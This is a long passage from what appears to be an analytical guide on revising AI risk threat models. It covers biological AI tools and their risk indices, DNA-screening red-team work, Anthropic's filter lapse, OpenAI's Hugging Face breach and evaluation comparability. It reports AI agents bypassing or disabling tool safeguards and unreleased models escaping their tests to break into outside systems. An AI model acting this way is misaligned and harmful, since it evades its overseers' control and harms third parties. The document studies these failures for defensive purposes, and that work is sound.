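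Scaling up experts' estimates to correct for this would have made their forecasts of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues worse, because those forecasts were already too high. Before the results came out, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. For novices with only the internet, the forecast was 12% and the result 6.6%. The virologists did worst, expecting 40% with AI and 30% with only the internet, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups were noisy. Forecasters seem to have underestimated what AI can do in tests and overestimated how much it helps people in practice.

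The usual defence of panels is that there is nothing better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on a forecasting tournament for its estimates of biological catastrophe, and accepts that they may be wrong but considers them probably the best in the world. I think this is a good defence when no test can supply the answer, as with how many criminals would attempt an attack or how likely a rare disaster is. It is a poor defence for using a panel to judge whether an AI can match a team of virologists, because a developer can test that directly. The developer should never postpone the test because a panel expects the answer to be no until 2030.

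Agreement between panels is weaker evidence than it seems, even where a panel is the only source. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a certain increase in what science undergraduates could do with AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty. But there are few historical cases to learn from, and if the reviewers all reasoned from the same ones, they could all have made the same mistake.

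Jackson and colleagues think expert estimates are used heavily partly to make up for weak evaluations. A developer should therefore treat a panel's figure as a placeholder in the assumptions log, and record the number of panellists and the spread of their answers alongside the usual details. If a developer had logged the 0.3% estimate with the virology test as its indicator, it would have had to consult the panel again as soon as it learned of o3's result.

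## Tracking specialised scientific models and tools

The virology test that overtook the forecasters' panel measured general chat models. A biological threat model can also go out of date because of specialised scientific models, which are AI models trained for a narrow scientific task and can't answer questions as a chat model does. A protein-design model, for example, proposes chains of amino acids that should fold into a protein with a chosen shape or function. A genome model, trained on DNA, predicts the effects of genetic changes and can write new sequences. Automated laboratory services, such as the cloud labs that Kemp and colleagues listed, belong on the same watch list.

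An AI company that tests only its own chat model won't notice when a specialised scientific model or tool improves. Tracking the largest biological models isn't enough either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that purpose-built tools still beat large biological foundation models on specific tasks.

### When a chat model can run the tools

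In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that chat models mainly lower the barriers for people with little training, while design tools mainly extend what experts can do. Together, they could make the worst possible harm more severe and put it within reach of more people.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) recommends testing AI agents and biological tools together. Many biological tools need a user who can write scripts, prepare data and interpret technical output. An AI agent, a model that plans and operates software by itself, can do some of that work. More people can then use the tool, even though the tool itself is no more powerful and the chat model may score the same on biology questions.

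In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for the research organisation RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic project. The researchers then had agents run two tools on simplified tasks. The agents completed some of the tasks, but most were inconsistent, and they often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unaided. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. The main weakness therefore seems to have been in operating software, a skill that AI developers are working hard to improve for commercial reasons.

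Commercial models also refused many of the riskier questions, or a filter blocked them. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have answered. Refusals don't explain the whole drop on realistic questions, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse on them. Still, evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since someone may later find a way around the safeguard.

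SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a similar mixture of effective and inconsistent use of protein-design tools. The inconsistency may not last long. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen molecule, as many drugs do) against 14 targets. Anthropic does not make such capabilities generally available in its most capable model. A company's announcement of a success is weak evidence of how often similar projects fail, but the assumption that "agents run design tools unreliably" should be dated June 2026 in an assumptions log and retested.

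The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable the safeguards built into individual tools. A rating based on how a tool behaves with a human user may therefore be too favourable.

### From 1,131 tools to 57 ratings

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which is a good model for an inventory. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team built it.

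The team defined eight classes of tool, ranging from protein engineering and vaccine design to automating experiments. It then found 1,131 tools: 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. (Other accounts of the index give a total of 1,107.) From these it picked out 367 with potentially state-of-the-art capabilities, then chose 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. It rated each of the 57 for misuse-relevant capability and for maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

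RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools Red, meaning that the team recommended action, and 15 Amber, meaning that they needed a case-by-case look. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

The team selected the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities and variety, so the share rated Red (13, or 23%) may not hold for all 1,131 tools. Applying it to the full set would give about 260 Red tools, but the data don't support that estimate.

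The index's best-known finding is that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be Red, and the figure does not by itself show that developers were especially careless with dangerous tools. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report the more useful result that the index showed no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility. This suggests that developers did not restrict their more dangerous tools any more than the rest. With 57 tools, though, a correlation would have to be about 0.26 or higher to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a weak tendency towards caution.

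A developer copying the method should keep the component ratings as well as the combined score. A tool that moves from Amber to Red because someone posted it online needs a different remedy from one that moves because it gained a new capability.

Outsiders can't check the individual ratings because, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, point out, the index does not name its 57 tools. That is understandable, since a public list of Red tools would help the wrong people. But ratings like these depend on the judgement of a few specialists, and another group might judge differently. A developer can measure this by having a second team rate the same tools without seeing the first team's answers. Some agreement will be luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

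κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both teams assigned the three ratings at random in the index's proportions, they would agree on 38% of tools. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.52, which means they have achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The developer should then treat the line between Amber and Red as unclear and have the teams discuss the tools they rated differently.

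### What to record about each tool

The index's two ratings leave out something a threat model needs, namely how much skill a user must have. A developer should record this twice, once for a person working alone and once for a person with the best current AI agent. These ratings are invented:

| Tool | Capability | Maturity | Openness | Skill needed alone | Skill needed with an agent | Linked assumption |
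|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Designs single proteins | Other laboratories have confirmed the results | Anyone can download it | Specialist | Trained biologist | Only specialists can use design tools |
| Genome model | Writes long DNA sequences | Only its developer has tested it | Approved users | Specialist | Specialist | AI cannot reliably predict how a new virus would behave in people |
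| Laboratory service | Runs routine experiments | In commercial use | Registered organisations | Some training | Little training | A harmful project needs skilled people in the laboratory |

Chan and colleagues offer a useful order of achievements for the capability column. It starts with predicting a protein's structure or function and improving an existing sequence, moves on to designing a protein, a gene and a genome-length sequence, and ends with producing a living organism and then one with hazardous properties. A tool that reaches a new step deserves attention sooner than one that slightly improves on a step already reached.

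The last column links each tool to an assumption in the threat models, so the inventory is more than a list of tools. In the first row, the agent has already undermined the assumption, because a trained biologist no longer needs to be a specialist. If a Red tool has no linked assumption, either the tool doesn't matter to the developer's threat models or the threat models have left out a route to harm.

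The ratings also help evaluators decide what to test. Testing all 57 tools with each of seven agents would take 399 combinations, while testing only the 13 Red tools with the two best agents would take 26. This shortcut could miss pairs of Amber tools that become dangerous when an agent uses them together, so evaluators should also test a few such pairs.

### Epoch's wider net

Epoch AI has since built a much larger inventory, using classes adapted from the index. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, covers models released since September 2024. Researchers used language models to filter roughly 34,000 papers and extract the details, which yielded 1,196 models. A person fully reviewed only the 72 most notable.

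Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, or 1.4% excluding general-purpose frontier models. Epoch's staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard, which removed false claims but didn't recover safeguards that the software had missed, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Not all of these safeguards are strong. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data on viruses that infect humans, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored some of the missing ability through further training. The result was modest, but it shows that safeguards can weaken after release, so their ratings should also be dated.

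Inventories of this kind are hard to compare over time. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* described an earlier Epoch dataset of just over 360 models. The new total is more than three times as large, but the increase may not reflect growth in the field alone, because Epoch also changed how it searched and the new database can count different sizes of one model as separate entries. The release dates in the index are better evidence of growth. Almost as many of its tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

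Epoch's inventory starts with papers, so it can miss tools that companies keep private. The researchers say they have limited insight into models developed inside biotech and pharmaceutical firms. They also left out papers they would have had to buy individually. None of the nine categories covers laboratory services, so a developer would have to track those separately, for instance by asking providers what they offer and how they check customers.

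The database does record which models developers built from others. About one in five started from an existing model, 58 of them from the ESM-2 family of protein models. If somebody finds a new dangerous use for a base model, a reviewer can look up the models built from it instead of starting again.

Training compute, which developers have used to trigger reviews of general models, is a poor guide for specialised models. Epoch found that the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier AI runs, and that a lack of good data seems to hold the field back more than a lack of compute. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies likewise expect biological tools to keep depending on large datasets. The release of a major new dataset could therefore be an early indicator of the tools that people will train on it.

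### How quickly the ratings age

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in 2025. The report found that biological models had limited ability to predict pathogenesis, or how an agent causes disease. It also concluded that no available AI tool could design a new working virus from scratch.

Later work has weakened the second conclusion. Researchers have since used genome models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and Chan and colleagues report that 16 of these worked in the laboratory. The designs built on a known virus, so one could still defend the original claim by saying they were not "from scratch". But Chan and colleagues write that, as of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments.

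A developer that had copied the National Academies' sentence into its log would now have to argue over two words. It would have done better to log two separate claims. The claim that AI cannot design a working virus of any kind is no longer true, but the claim that AI cannot reliably predict how a new virus would behave in people still seems true. NTI reported in May 2026 that biological models still struggled with viral mutations and with cases unlike their training data.

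NTI's scans are an easy way to keep such entries current. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* drew on 21 experts and looked three years ahead. The spring edition followed about two months later and found that the tools had been refined but had not fundamentally changed. However, Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, also noted that AI agents that write code had lowered the barriers to computational biology. That would change the skill ratings in the table above but not the capability ratings.

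The index itself gives some idea of how often to redo a full set of ratings. When the team did its research, most of the 57 leading tools were less than 18 months old. If leading tools continue to appear at that pace, a set of ratings that is t months old will omit at least this share of the current ones:

1 − 0.5^(t/18)

The index would omit 21% of the leading tools after six months and 37% after a year. It has been public for 13 months, which suggests it now omits about two-fifths of them. This estimate is crude, and many new tools will resemble old ones. But a yearly search looks too slow, and a six-monthly one would be a reasonable start.

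Tools need re-rating sooner if someone releases a restricted model, if a new AI agent can operate the tool, or if an independent laboratory confirms the tool's capabilities. Confirmation can take months, because developers can publish computer results long before anyone has grown a cell or made a protein. The maturity rating should distinguish between what a developer claims and what others have confirmed. An unconfirmed claim is a reason to schedule another review and should not be recorded as "no capability".

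RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static" and is developing the Risk Index Observatory as a successor to the index. RAND plans to search the web automatically, have a language model sort the results, and pass the important ones to experts. This should shorten the wait for a rating. But the language model will read the tools' technical descriptions, and the developer of a drug-design tool may not mention how else it could be used.

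### Tools or hands-on skill

Better tools matter less if would-be attackers mostly fail in the laboratory. *The International AI Safety Report*'s update of October 2025 suggested that partial automation and the spread of AI tools could make specialised knowledge and laboratory skills less of a barrier. *International AI Safety Report 2025* illustrated that spread with the index's tool counts, but these don't measure what people manage to do with the tools.

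Part of the evidence that hands-on skill is the main limit comes from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI did not make novices more likely to finish the core tasks. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with chat models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the tasks were computer-based. An earlier sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), reported no known case of anyone misusing a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm. It called for studies of the whole chain from design to use, but such studies are still scarce.

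Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue by contrast that current models can already guide motivated users. Their evidence is what models tell people, which is weaker than watching people succeed. But the trial's participants were novice volunteers, so it can't settle what a determined person with some training could do.

The two sides are partly talking about different actors. Suppose a project needs a design step that succeeds with probability d and laboratory work that succeeds with probability h. If the two are independent, the chance of overall success is:

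P = d × h

Suppose a new tool raises d from 0.2 to 0.8. For a novice with h = 0.05, P rises from 1% to 4%. For a trained group with h = 0.5, it rises from 10% to 40%. The tool multiplies both chances by four, but the trained group gains ten times as many percentage points. If the project doesn't need a new design, d is already 1 and the tool doesn't raise P. A threat model should therefore specify the actor and whether the route depends on design before identifying what limits that actor.

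A larger trial could shift views on both sides. It would give novices and trained biologists harmless stand-in tasks to do with the internet alone, with a current AI agent, or with an agent and specialised tools. If the tools clearly raised completion rates for novices, people who think skill is the main barrier should change their minds. If the tools made little difference even for trained biologists, Brent and McKelvey's position would be much harder to defend. Hong and colleagues' trial had about 77 people per group, and 6.6% of those without AI finished. At that completion rate, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Easier tasks would lower that number because more people would finish them.

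Automation could change what needs testing before anyone runs such a trial. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system, directed by AI agents, that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. If laboratory services offer this to remote customers, an attacker may no longer need hands-on skill, and the assumption in the table's last row will fail. The developer would then have to log a different assumption about which customers these services accept and whether they check what an experiment is for.

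## Turning red-team findings and incidents into revisions

Red-team findings and incidents are some of the strongest evidence a developer gets because they show that something has already failed, whereas inventories, panels and scans are used to anticipate changes. Staff can easily waste this evidence by fixing whatever broke and closing the ticket without revising the threat model.

### Repair, correct or revise

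A developer can respond to a finding by repairing a safeguard, correcting a test or revising the threat model. Suppose a red team gets the assistant in the invoice-fraud example to pose as a supplier, although a filter should have stopped it. If the filter had a bug, the developer should repair it. If the red team also notices that the simulated clerks are far more suspicious than real ones, the evaluators should correct the simulation and run it again. If the assistant carried on the exchange for four days without help, that casts doubt on the assumption, recorded in the log, that a person must steer it. The developer should then review the threat model, even if the filter has been repaired.

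One finding can call for all three responses. The repair usually wins because it is urgent and somebody already owns the broken part.

A useful rule is to revise the threat model when a finding contradicts a logged assumption, and otherwise to record the reason for not revising it. A colleague should be able to check that reason later, as they could with "The filter had a bug, and no entry assumed that the filter worked" but not with "Not material". If a finding contradicts a claim that the threat model depended on but nobody wrote down, the developer should add the missing entry, mark it as false and revise the model.

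The rule applies regardless of how much damage the incident did. A harmless discovery by a red team may invalidate the entry that the rest depend on, while an expensive fraud may not invalidate any.

### From report to repeated test

The horizon scan for invoice fraud turned up suppliers that let AI agents answer their phones. Suppose a red-teamer now rings ten such agents and four of them confirm a false account number. These invented steps show what should follow:

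| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Report | The red-teamer records the date, the ten products, the script and the result |
| Triage | A second person repeats two of the calls and looks up which log entries they bear on |
| Owner | The customer security manager takes the finding, because she owns the entry on phone checks |
| Changed assumption | "Most firms ring the supplier" still stands at 81%. She adds "the call catches a false account number" and marks it false where an AI agent answers |
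| Repair | The makers of the phone agents change their products |
| Repeated test | The evaluation lead rings the same ten agents, then ten that were not in the first batch |

Triage needs a default for findings that nobody can settle quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the one the company adopted for its monitoring alerts in August 2026. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. A threat model can use a slower version, changing an assumption's entry to "unknown" if nobody has shown within two weeks of a finding that the assumption still holds.

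The repeated test includes new products because a maker can fix the exact call that somebody reported and little else. If none of the original ten agents fails the second time, the change almost certainly helped, since a 40% failure rate would produce that result less than 1% of the time. But ten calls without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### A gap in DNA screening

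Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for sequences linked to dangerous proteins. Wittmann and colleagues red-teamed that software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran the sequences through four screening programs. The work took place entirely on computers.

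The programs varied widely, and the weakest flagged only about 23% of the altered sequences. After updates, the programs flagged on average about 72% of all the sequences and 97% of those most likely, according to computer predictions, to keep the original protein's function. The 23% and 97% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is for one program and the second is an average for a selected group of sequences.

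The failed assumption was that a dangerous protein would look enough like a known one for the software to recognise it. The updates repaired the safeguard, but a threat model that relied on screening still needed a new entry with the measured detection rate, the date and the design tools used. About 3% of the sequences rated most likely to work still got through after the updates. Nobody made these proteins in the study, so "likely to work" is a prediction and belongs in the log as a separate assumption. Better design tools could lower the detection rate again even if the screening software stays the same, so the test is worth repeating when such tools come out.

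### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes an eleven-month lapse that began in May 2025. According to Constantin, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access through outside vendors, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The fault disabled logging as well as blocking, so there were no alerts to review.

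Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so the company had never examined its mistaken assumption that the filters covered all the traffic that mattered.

After the discovery, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the rest, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but with only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts checked, up to about 35 could plausibly be concerning, and Sonnet 5 may have missed others.

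Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse raised real-world risk, but it now rates the February risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons (kinds that already exist) as "low" instead of "very low". I think this was correct. The company had found a hole it didn't know about, so it concluded that similar holes were more likely than it had thought, which is true even if no one used this one.

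The filters were running by April 2026, but the public didn't learn until mid-August that February's rating had been wrong. Anthropic's off-cycle updates depend on the release or use of a more capable model, so a failed safeguard doesn't trigger one. A developer could fix this by promising to publish a short correction whenever a finding changes a published rating.

### A higher rating on the same argument

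*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says that the ratings for two of the report's four threat models rose, neither above "low". One was misalignment in high-stakes settings, whose rating Anthropic raised from "very low" after the break-ins during testing. The company said it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, and that its arguments "likely still support" the old one.

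Anthropic sets out those arguments as eight numbered claims, much like an assumptions log. The claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the harm from known misalignment is low, and that its threat modelling is sufficient. If the incidents justified a higher rating, they should have weakened at least one of the eight claims. Anthropic raised the overall rating without changing the argument, which made it hard to tell what evidence would lower it again.

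Two of thezvi's criticisms may call for revisions. He doubts that Anthropic would notice dangerous behaviour, since it found the break-ins only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. That review covered 141,006 test runs, according to the letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. He also objects that the threat model covers only harm that an AI intends, because he thinks most of the harm in OpenAI's incident was incidental to what its models were trying to do. If he is right, the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient needs to be revised, and a new rating doesn't do that.

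Anthropic's choice is still defensible. Tracing an incident to a particular claim takes time, and until that is done a cautious rating is better than a stale one. thezvi himself accepts "low" as the minimum because the whole argument might be wrong, and leans towards "medium". But he points out that the labels have no strict definition. Senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against the change with no definition to settle it, the same problem as with "severe harm" in DeepMind's scheming case.

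### OpenAI's framework

In the OpenAI incident, unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Bringing in outsiders was sensible because people who have made a mistaken assumption are badly placed to judge on their own how wrong it was.

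OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had, roughly, wrongly assumed that work it did not monitor could not cause serious harm.

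A second assumption, that OpenAI's models lacked long-range autonomy, was already on record. Fortune (2026) reports that critics said in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated. By OpenAI's account, then, whether the safeguards were required depended on this assumption. The Hugging Face incident seems to overturn it, since the models involved reportedly worked independently for days. The incident doesn't prove OpenAI wrong about February, because those were different models.

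OpenAI's first response was to isolate risky work more strictly, pause some training for two weeks, and extend monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a change to the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, although OpenAI had published a revised version in April 2025. OpenAI, which uses the word "evolve", wants the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment, and to reflect the environments in which models operate. This revises the threat model to include serious harm that begins in a test, before anyone outside the company has access.

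eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asks whether the next framework will make the emergency safeguards permanent. It matters because a repair with no written assumption behind it is easy to undo. In a year's time, somebody will want that 20% back, and the person defending it will need to point to the entry that explains the cost. It should also be clear who that person is. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

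### What misuse reports add

Developers learn more about who is trying to misuse a model from the accounts they shut down than from tests, which measure what the model can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic says some individuals attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. A threat model that assumes only states carry out complex attacks would need revising on that evidence, and the owner of the assumption that the fraudsters are established groups should call the banks now instead of waiting for the next review.

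The biological cases are harder to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. The people in its five case studies were working scientists, and the company could not be certain whether they intended harm. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further and described researchers who had used the models to develop such weapons. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that the use "could support" weapons development, and a log should keep Anthropic's wording. The cases challenge a threat model that considers only malicious novices, and they suggest that a developer often can't infer intent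 from a conversation.

Misuse reports include only what the developer detected, and Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical. If n people misuse a model and the developer catches a share d of them, the number of known cases is:

n × d

Suppose 200 fraudsters use the assistant in each half-year. A developer that catches 20% of them knows of 40 cases. If it then installs a better detector and catches 40%, it knows of 80, and misuse seems to have doubled. The mix of detected cases can also be misleading. If 100 of the fraudsters are newcomers and 100 belong to established groups, a developer that catches half of the newcomers and a tenth of the others will find that 50 of its 60 cases involve newcomers.

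Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's output. The stronger safeguards on these models may be working, fewer criminals may have access to them, or the people who misuse them may hide it better. On the feedback platforms, where the filters logged nothing for eleven months, d must have been close to zero. Finding no cases therefore doesn't show that nobody is attempting a kind of misuse, although a single confirmed case would show that somebody is.

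### Reports from outsiders

Developers also depend on outsiders to tell them what they have missed. In April 2026, a tip from outside Anthropic led it to discover that a few contractors were using its models beyond their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, which the contractors could access without the biological filters for about two weeks. Constantin reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

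*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a regular channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. The idea comes from software security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw privately and give it time to respond before they publish. A coordinator would receive reports from developers and outside researchers, assess them, and pass them to government agencies and others who could prepare defences.

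The comparison with software is limited, because a developer can't patch an ability out of a model that people have already downloaded. The people who need the warning may then work for other organizations. In the DNA study, the researchers kept their findings confidential for months while the makers of the screening software fixed it.

A coordinator would hold a collection of reports that attackers would want, and it might receive more weak reports than it could assess. A developer can reduce the number of weak reports by publishing its less sensitive assumptions and asking outsiders to name the one that their finding contradicts. Researchers may also hesitate to probe a commercial model if they could lose their accounts for doing so.

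Disclosure also helps other developers. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's transcript review, and Anthropic says it published the lapse in its filters partly so that others would check for the same gap. In August, Constantin found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Overreacting to one incident

An incident with a famous victim attracts more attention than a dull one that carries the same information. Before changing an entry, its owner should ask how surprising the incident would be if the entry were true. In the fraud log, the assumed success rate for fraudulent requests made without AI is 2 in 100. If criminals send 1,000 such requests, about 20 should succeed, so a newspaper story about one success is no reason to change the figure, however large the loss. But if another entry gives £1 million as the most a firm can lose to a single fraud,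 one loss of £5 million disproves it.

OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it did have separate evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and much of the extra monitoring would have made sense without the breach. A useful check for any hurried revision is whether it would make sense without the incident that prompted it. A change that makes sense only as protection against an exact repeat of that incident is probably a repair rather than a revision.

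The developer can repair the safeguard the same day and take two weeks to revise the threat model, marking the affected entry "unknown" until then. Someone who did not work on the incident should read the draft, because people who have just spent a week focused on the incident will tend to see the same problem in unrelated cases.

A record of past incidents also helps the developer judge how much the latest one matters. thezvi argues that a list of dangers, with an explanation of why each is under control, offers little reassurance unless it also holds up against dangers nobody prepared for. Incidents test this, so after each one the developer can note whether the threat model already included the route to harm. If three of the last five incidents followed routes it did not include, the threat model is too narrow, even if all five were minor.

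## Keeping results comparable when tests and models change

When evaluators correct a faulty test, such as the overly suspicious simulated clerks in the invoice-fraud example, they make its earlier results harder to compare with new ones. Suppose the assistant finished none of 50 exchanges unaided in March and finishes four of 50 in October. The assistant may have improved, the new clerks may be easier to fool, or someone may have started counting exchanges as "unaided" even when a person wrote the first message. Evaluators can't tell from the scores alone whether the AI, the test or the question changed.

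For some decisions the cause doesn't matter. The developer had decided that three successes would overturn its assumption that a person must steer the assistant, so four successes against realistic clerks overturn it even if the assistant hasn't changed. But the cause does matter for anything based on a trend, such as the review interval. The developer will review too often if it mistakes easier clerks for progress, and not often enough if harder clerks hide real progress.

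A change in the question is the easiest of the three to miss. METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate, but only a little over an hour for 80%. Comparing one model's 50% figure with another's 80% figure can therefore show a tenfold difference even if the models are equally capable.

Evaluators can keep results comparable by leaving part of a test unchanged, running the same models on the old and new versions, re-scoring old models on the new version, or using statistics to put many tests on one scale.

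### A frozen core

The developer could keep 20 of its 50 simulated exchanges unchanged and rewrite the other 30 for each review to match how clerks behave now. It could then use the 20 unchanged exchanges to tell whether the assistant had improved.

The main cost is precision. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

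At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points for 50 tasks and 11 points for 20, so a small core of tasks will reveal only large improvements.

A core set of tasks also becomes less useful over time, because models may come to solve nearly all of its tasks, or the tasks may leak into their training data. New tasks help to detect a leak. If a new model solves 18 of the 20 core tasks but only 15 of 30 new ones of similar difficulty, evaluators should suspect that core tasks leaked into its training data.

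They shouldn't treat such a gap as proof, though. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these out, most models' time horizons moved by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of the model's advantage to a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and the model also did well on other tasks of the same type. METR suspects the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

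### Overlap runs

In an overlap run, evaluators test the same models on the old and new versions. If rᵢ is model i's new score divided by its old one, the link factor for n models is the geometric mean of these ratios:

L = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Multiplying an old score by L estimates what the model would have scored on the new test. The geometric mean is the right average for ratios because a doubling and a halving should cancel out. The ordinary mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which would suggest a rise.

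The formula only works if the models, their tools and their computing budgets stay the same in both runs. The ratio should be about the same for weak and strong models, and the models tested in both runs should include some similar to those whose scores the developer wants to convert. Scores also shouldn't be too close to 0% or 100%, since a model that scored zero has no ratio and one that scored 98% can hardly improve.

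METR's change of test suite in January 2026 shows what happens when the ratio isn't constant. METR (2026) went from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, and moved to different software for running the tests. It listed results on both suites for seven models:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.65 |
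| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.11 |

METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old task suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, a factor of 1.11, with no change in the model. The link factor, which converts old results to the new suite, is 1.23 for the five newer models and 0.52 for the two versions of GPT-4. These differences offset each other, so the factor for all seven models is 0.96. Converting GPT-5's old result with this overall factor gives 133 minutes, but METR measured 214 on the new suite. A developer that mainly cares about current models should therefore calculate the factor from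 recent models and not use it for old ones.

METR had changed both the tasks and the software, so it also ran the original tasks on the new software. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes with the new software, then rose to 320 with the new tasks as well. The software change therefore multiplied the result by 0.93, and the task change multiplied it by 1.19. The margins of error are far too wide to trust this split for one model, but METR's comparisons across several models also suggest that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the change.

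### A false trend from mixed versions

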